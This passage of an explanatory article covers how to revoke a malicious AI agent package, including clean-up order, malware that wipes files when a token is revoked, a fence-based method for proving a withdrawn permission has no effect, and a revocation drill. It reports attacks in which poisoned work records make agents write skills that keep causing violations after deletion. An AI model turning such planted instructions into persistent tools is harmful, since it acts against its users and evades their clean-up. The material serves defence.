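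Their defence has two parts. The first removes traces from several places in one coordinated operation and keeps a receipt for each deletion. The second lets the agent read any remaining traces but tracks what it does with them, and steps in when the agent is about to turn them into something permanent or usable, such as a new tool. With the defence, 10 of the 88 attacks succeeded. However, the system blocked an action in about 8% of the 160 benchmark cases, while in 46% it only logged suspicious actions. Shan and colleagues say these logged decisions are not evidence of enforcement in a real product, where more attacks might succeed.

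Deleting or blocking everything related to the skill would also stop the agent from completing many harmless tasks. On 128 harmless tasks that resembled rebuilding a skill, the agent completed 84% with no defence, 74% with the standard defence, and 19% with an aggressive version.

*SkillJack* (2026) examined agents that turn records of past work into new skills. When those records contained malicious instructions, the resulting skills caused violations in 10 of 25 tasks. The skills still caused violations in eight tasks after the researchers deleted the original records. Anyone cleaning up after a revoked package therefore has to look for skills the agent wrote while the package was installed, as well as the package's own files.

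### The clean-up procedure

The order of the steps matters because some malware reacts to being removed. For the invoice add-on, the procedure would be:

1. Block renewal. The operator refuses to renew the add-on's lease and stops new installations, updates and grants of access to subagents.
2. Fence effects. The payment service and other outside services reject requests made under the withdrawn permission. If unknown code may have run, the device's owner also disconnects it from the network but leaves it switched on.
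3. Preserve evidence. An investigator copies the package, logs, agent settings and memory, lists the running programs and scheduled jobs, and records the hashes of suspicious files without opening or running them.
4. Stop processes. The investigator ends the add-on and every program it started. If a program immediately comes back, something else is restarting it, and the investigator has to disable that first.
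5. Remove triggers. These include jobs, startup entries, hooks, webhooks and queued tasks, along with any copies of the package.
6. Restore instructions and memory. The safest source is a copy from before the add-on first ran. If there isn't one, somebody has to read the entries written since then.
7. Rotate exposed credentials. The owner cancels every password, key and token the add-on could have read, and issues new ones from a clean device.
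8. Restart and observe. The investigator restarts the device, opens the agent and checks whether anything returns.

Replacing credentials comes late because cancelling a stolen one can trigger malware already on the machine, as in the attack Marinho describes. On 4 August 2026, an attacker took over the account behind keyv and cacheable, two widely used families of JavaScript packages, and released malicious versions. The malware stole credentials and installed a program that tested the stolen GitHub token every 60 seconds. If the token stopped working, the program ran a command that the attacker could change remotely. *When Revoking a Token Wipes a Machine* describes a similar incident at Infinum, in which cancelling the token first would have deleted everything in a developer's home folder.

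Disconnecting the device from the network keeps this trap from triggering, because the program reacts only to a refusal from GitHub and an offline device receives no reply. It also stops the malware from sending out more data. Marinho advises against switching the device off, which would destroy the evidence in its working memory. The evidence has to be copied promptly, since the program deletes itself after about 24 hours.

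Replacing credentials before removing a malicious hook can fail unnoticed. eSecurity Planet's *Claude Code MCP Attack Enables Persistent Token Theft* reports that such a hook could keep rewriting the agent's connection settings and capture the new tokens too.

While the owner waits to cancel the old token, the thief can keep using it. Once every device that might contain the trap is offline, the owner could cancel the token immediately from a clean computer, as long as nobody reconnects the devices before removing the malware. If some devices can't be disconnected, the owner has to weigh the continuing theft against the possible loss of files. A recent offline backup makes that decision much easier. The risk to files is not a reason to delay cancelling tokens that only the operator's own servers have held.

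The final step needs a real restart, because closing a conversation may leave the agent's stored memory unchanged. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) describes a test in which researchers plant an instruction in one session, restart the agent's main program so that it forgets the conversation but keeps its files, and then make an ordinary request to see whether the instruction still has an effect. An investigator can do the same after a clean-up without planting anything. One day without unwanted activity is weak evidence that the clean-up worked, because a monthly job might not run for weeks, so it is more reliable to read the agent's schedules than to wait for scheduled jobs to run.

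### When to rebuild the device

Rebuilding means erasing the device and reinstalling its software from trusted sources. Marinho recommends it for any machine on which the keyv malware ran, and for the servers that companies use to build and test software, because the attacker could have run any code, and removing every item on a published list could still leave something else behind.

After an agent package is revoked, rebuilding is the only adequate response if unknown code ran with the user's full access, if a removed item reappears, or if the logs don't show what the package did. Cleaning is usually enough if the package ran in a sandbox and didn't escape it, or if a package that wasn't malicious made mistakes and the runtime recorded everything the package created.

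A rebuilt laptop can be reinfected. The malicious keyv repository contained hooks that ran when someone merely opened the downloaded folder, so even a security engineer investigating the attack could trigger them. The owner should inspect project folders and agent settings before restoring them from a backup. Rebuilding the laptop also doesn't affect webhooks, queued tasks, subagents or stolen credentials on other companies' servers.

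### What an operator may do on someone else's device

The operator's authority over a device it doesn't own depends on what the user or employer has agreed to. The host runtime's terms could reasonably allow the operator to stop a revoked package, quarantine its files, and disable any jobs and hooks that the runtime recorded as created by the package. Users should know about these powers before they install anything.

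The operator should ask for permission each time it searches the rest of the device or removes something from it. Finding an unrecorded implant might require reading private files, and removing it might require deleting something the user created. The operator should also supply a tool or instructions that the owner can run. Laws against unauthorised computer access may apply even to an operator that is trying to help. On a company's laptop, permission should come from the administrator, who may need to keep evidence.

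An operator should never rebuild a device remotely without the owner's explicit agreement. If the owner refuses, the operator can still block the package at its own servers, ask outside services to reject its credentials and record the device as unconfirmed.

### Proving that a withdrawn permission has no further effect

Even a careful clean-up does not prove that nothing is still pending. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, September 2026) proposes a method for checking this. The method tracks one permission and everything that depends on it, instead of checking whether a particular program has stopped.

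Their central example is a worker that acts under two permissions. Suppose a payment agent works for the invoice add-on under permission A and for the team's expenses agent under permission B. Just before the operator revokes A, the add-on reserves some money and puts a payment message in a queue. The operator then receives confirmation that the task is cancelled, revokes the add-on's token and sees that the add-on's process has ended. All three observations are accurate, but the message is still in the queue, and the reservation can become a payment when the payment agent collects it.

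Shutting down the payment agent would prevent this, but employees would stop receiving their expenses. Leaving it running would let it keep using A's authority. Under Zhu and Wang's method, the payment service rejects anything that relies on A, but the agent keeps working under B. A task that began under A can continue only if B allows exactly the same operation on its own, and the system must record the switch in a single step. Permission to pay expenses would not normally cover a supplier's invoice, so the queued payment stops. A task that needs both permissions also stops when A ends.

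The method has five steps:

1. The system that issues permissions retires A and creates nothing new under it. At the same moment, it fixes a list of every service that A could reach and every message already sent under A.
2. Each service installs a fence. It rejects later requests under A and issues a receipt for each relevant request it accepted before the fence.
3. Each service reports on every task, credential, timer and reservation that relied on A. Each one must have ended, taken effect before the fence or moved to another valid permission.
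4. The services account for every message. A listed service must have accepted it, a fence must have rejected it, or it must have expired.
5. A separate program checks the signed reports and combines them.

The fourth step is necessary because two honest services can both report that they have no work left while a message travels between them. One reports an empty outbox just before sending, and the other an empty inbox just before receiving. The method therefore requires that

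messages sent = messages listed at the start = messages accounted for

with the same individual messages in each group. Suppose the list contains messages 71, 72 and 73, but the services account for 71, 73 and 80. The totals match, but message 72 could still cause a payment, so the operator can't treat the permission as stopped.

The checking program gives one of three verdicts:

- Stopped, which Zhu and Wang call "quiescent", means that every listed service and message is accounted for, and no listed service will accept a new action under A.
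- Not stopped means that the evidence identifies something that can still act, such as the message in the queue.
- Cannot tell means that evidence is missing or contradictory, for example because the payment service hasn't replied.

If one service has a live task and another hasn't replied, the verdict is "not stopped", because a known problem takes priority over a missing reply. Waiting or retrying doesn't change "cannot tell" to "stopped" unless it produces new evidence. A "stopped" verdict doesn't mean that anyone has reversed earlier actions. If the payment service accepted a payment before its fence, a "stopped" verdict requires a receipt for that payment, not a refund.

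### What the 17 tests covered

Zhu and Wang built a working version and ran 17 test cases, all of which gave the expected result.

| Situation | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Task cancelled, nothing else done | 2 | A late action took effect after the cancellation |
| Permission retired, no fence | 1 | A late action took effect; not stopped |
| Permission retired and fence installed | 2 | Late action rejected; stopped |
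| System restarted, or a program held outdated information | 2 | Late action rejected; stopped |
| Two actions accepted before the fence | 1 | Both had receipts; stopped |
| Work moved to another valid permission | 1 | Work continued; stopped for the old permission |
| Task or message still open | 2 | Not stopped |
| Service unable to supply evidence, or fence missing | 2 | Cannot tell |
| Invalid, conflicting or repeated requests | 4 | Invalid and conflicting requests rejected; an exact repeat returned the original certificate |

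The first three rows give the most informative comparison. In each, the worker had already scheduled the action before anyone intervened. Neither cancelling the task nor retiring the permission stopped the action, but adding a fence did.

Zhu and Wang also wrote a separate checker, which agreed with all 17 results. They then gave it 44 records of test runs, in which they had changed the events and recalculated the hashes so that the files looked intact. The checker rejected all 44 because it worked out what should have happened in each case instead of only comparing hashes.

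All of this ran on local software with harmless simulated actions. The researchers didn't test a real mail service, payment company or agent platform, and they chose both the cases and the expected results. The tests are good evidence that the program follows its own rules, but they don't show whether outside companies could or would supply what it needs.

### A complete inventory and cooperative services

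Zhu and Wang prove mathematically that the method never gives a false "stopped" verdict if several assumptions hold. The most demanding is that the list from the first step includes every service, queue and route through which the permission could cause an effect. If the invoice add-on has a forgotten webhook at a service that isn't on the list, the verdict doesn't cover that webhook.

Each listed service must also expose its unfinished work, enforce the fence, report accurately and keep records that survive a crash. The evidence depends on the kind of service.

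| Service | Evidence needed | What would prevent a "stopped" verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Remote agent task | Final status, and a list of any tasks it created | Only an acknowledgement of the cancellation |
| Service that issues credentials | Proof that it refuses the old credential and any derived from it | Another service that still relies on an earlier approval |
| Queue or scheduler | A fence on new entries, and an outcome for every accepted message | A forgotten job or a gap in the message numbers |
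| Payment service | A check at the moment of payment, and a final result for each reservation | Uncertainty over whether a payment went through |

Some services offer no way to check unfinished work, block it or learn its outcome. The correct verdict for these services is always "cannot tell", because a service that has stopped looks the same from outside as one with a payment still waiting.

The method therefore suits a company that controls its agents' network and can require evidence from its suppliers. It is much less useful against a malicious skill on a home laptop, because the skill can change local files or use a stolen password without going through any listed service. The owner still has to search for anything that could restart the skill in the background, and may have to rebuild the device.

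### A revocation drill

An operator can test its whole procedure by revoking a harmless package that it has deliberately made hard to stop:

1. The operator creates a test package and installs it on a random sample of devices whose owners have agreed to take part. The sample should include some devices that are often offline.
2. On each device, the package creates a scheduled job that sends a numbered request to a test service every minute. Each installation also places a task in a queue, due half an hour after the planned revocation.
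3. The operator copies a test credential to a separate computer, which uses it every minute as a thief might.
4. The operator checks that all three work, because a job that never ran would look like a successful revocation. It also leaves an identical package running on a few other devices. If those stop too, the test service has probably failed.
5. The staff who would handle a real incident revoke the test package in the usual way.
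6. The operator restarts some of the devices, makes an ordinary request to each agent and keeps watching until the longest lease has lapsed.
7. The operator compares the test service's log with the devices' receipts, then removes everything it planted.

The first measurement is the time from the revocation order to the last action that the test service accepted. Suppose the operator gives the order at 10:00 on 200 devices and gets these results:

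| Planted item | Last accepted action | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled job | 10:12 | The slowest online device received the order late |
| Queued task | 10:30 | Four installations used a second queue without a fence |
| Test credential | 10:59 | The access token remained valid until it expired |

The result is 59 minutes, even though every online device had stopped its scheduled job within 12 minutes. Rejected attempts don't count towards this figure, but the operator should investigate them, because each one shows that something is still trying to act.

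The second measurement is the share of devices with a confirmed revocation. Suppose 190 of the 200 devices send receipts and the other 10 stay offline. The four installations with late tasks are among the 190, so 186 devices count as confirmed, or 93% of the sample. Leaving out the offline devices would raise the figure to 98%, but the package is most likely to survive on those devices. The operator should list them as "cannot tell" until they reconnect and send evidence.

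Even if all 200 devices passed, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 1.5%, or 1,500 devices out of 100,000.

So far, the drill tests only items the operator knows about. To test the search as well, a second team could hide harmless jobs, hooks and memory entries on test devices without telling the clean-up team. If the clean-up team finds 17 of 20, it can add entries to its inventory for the three it missed.
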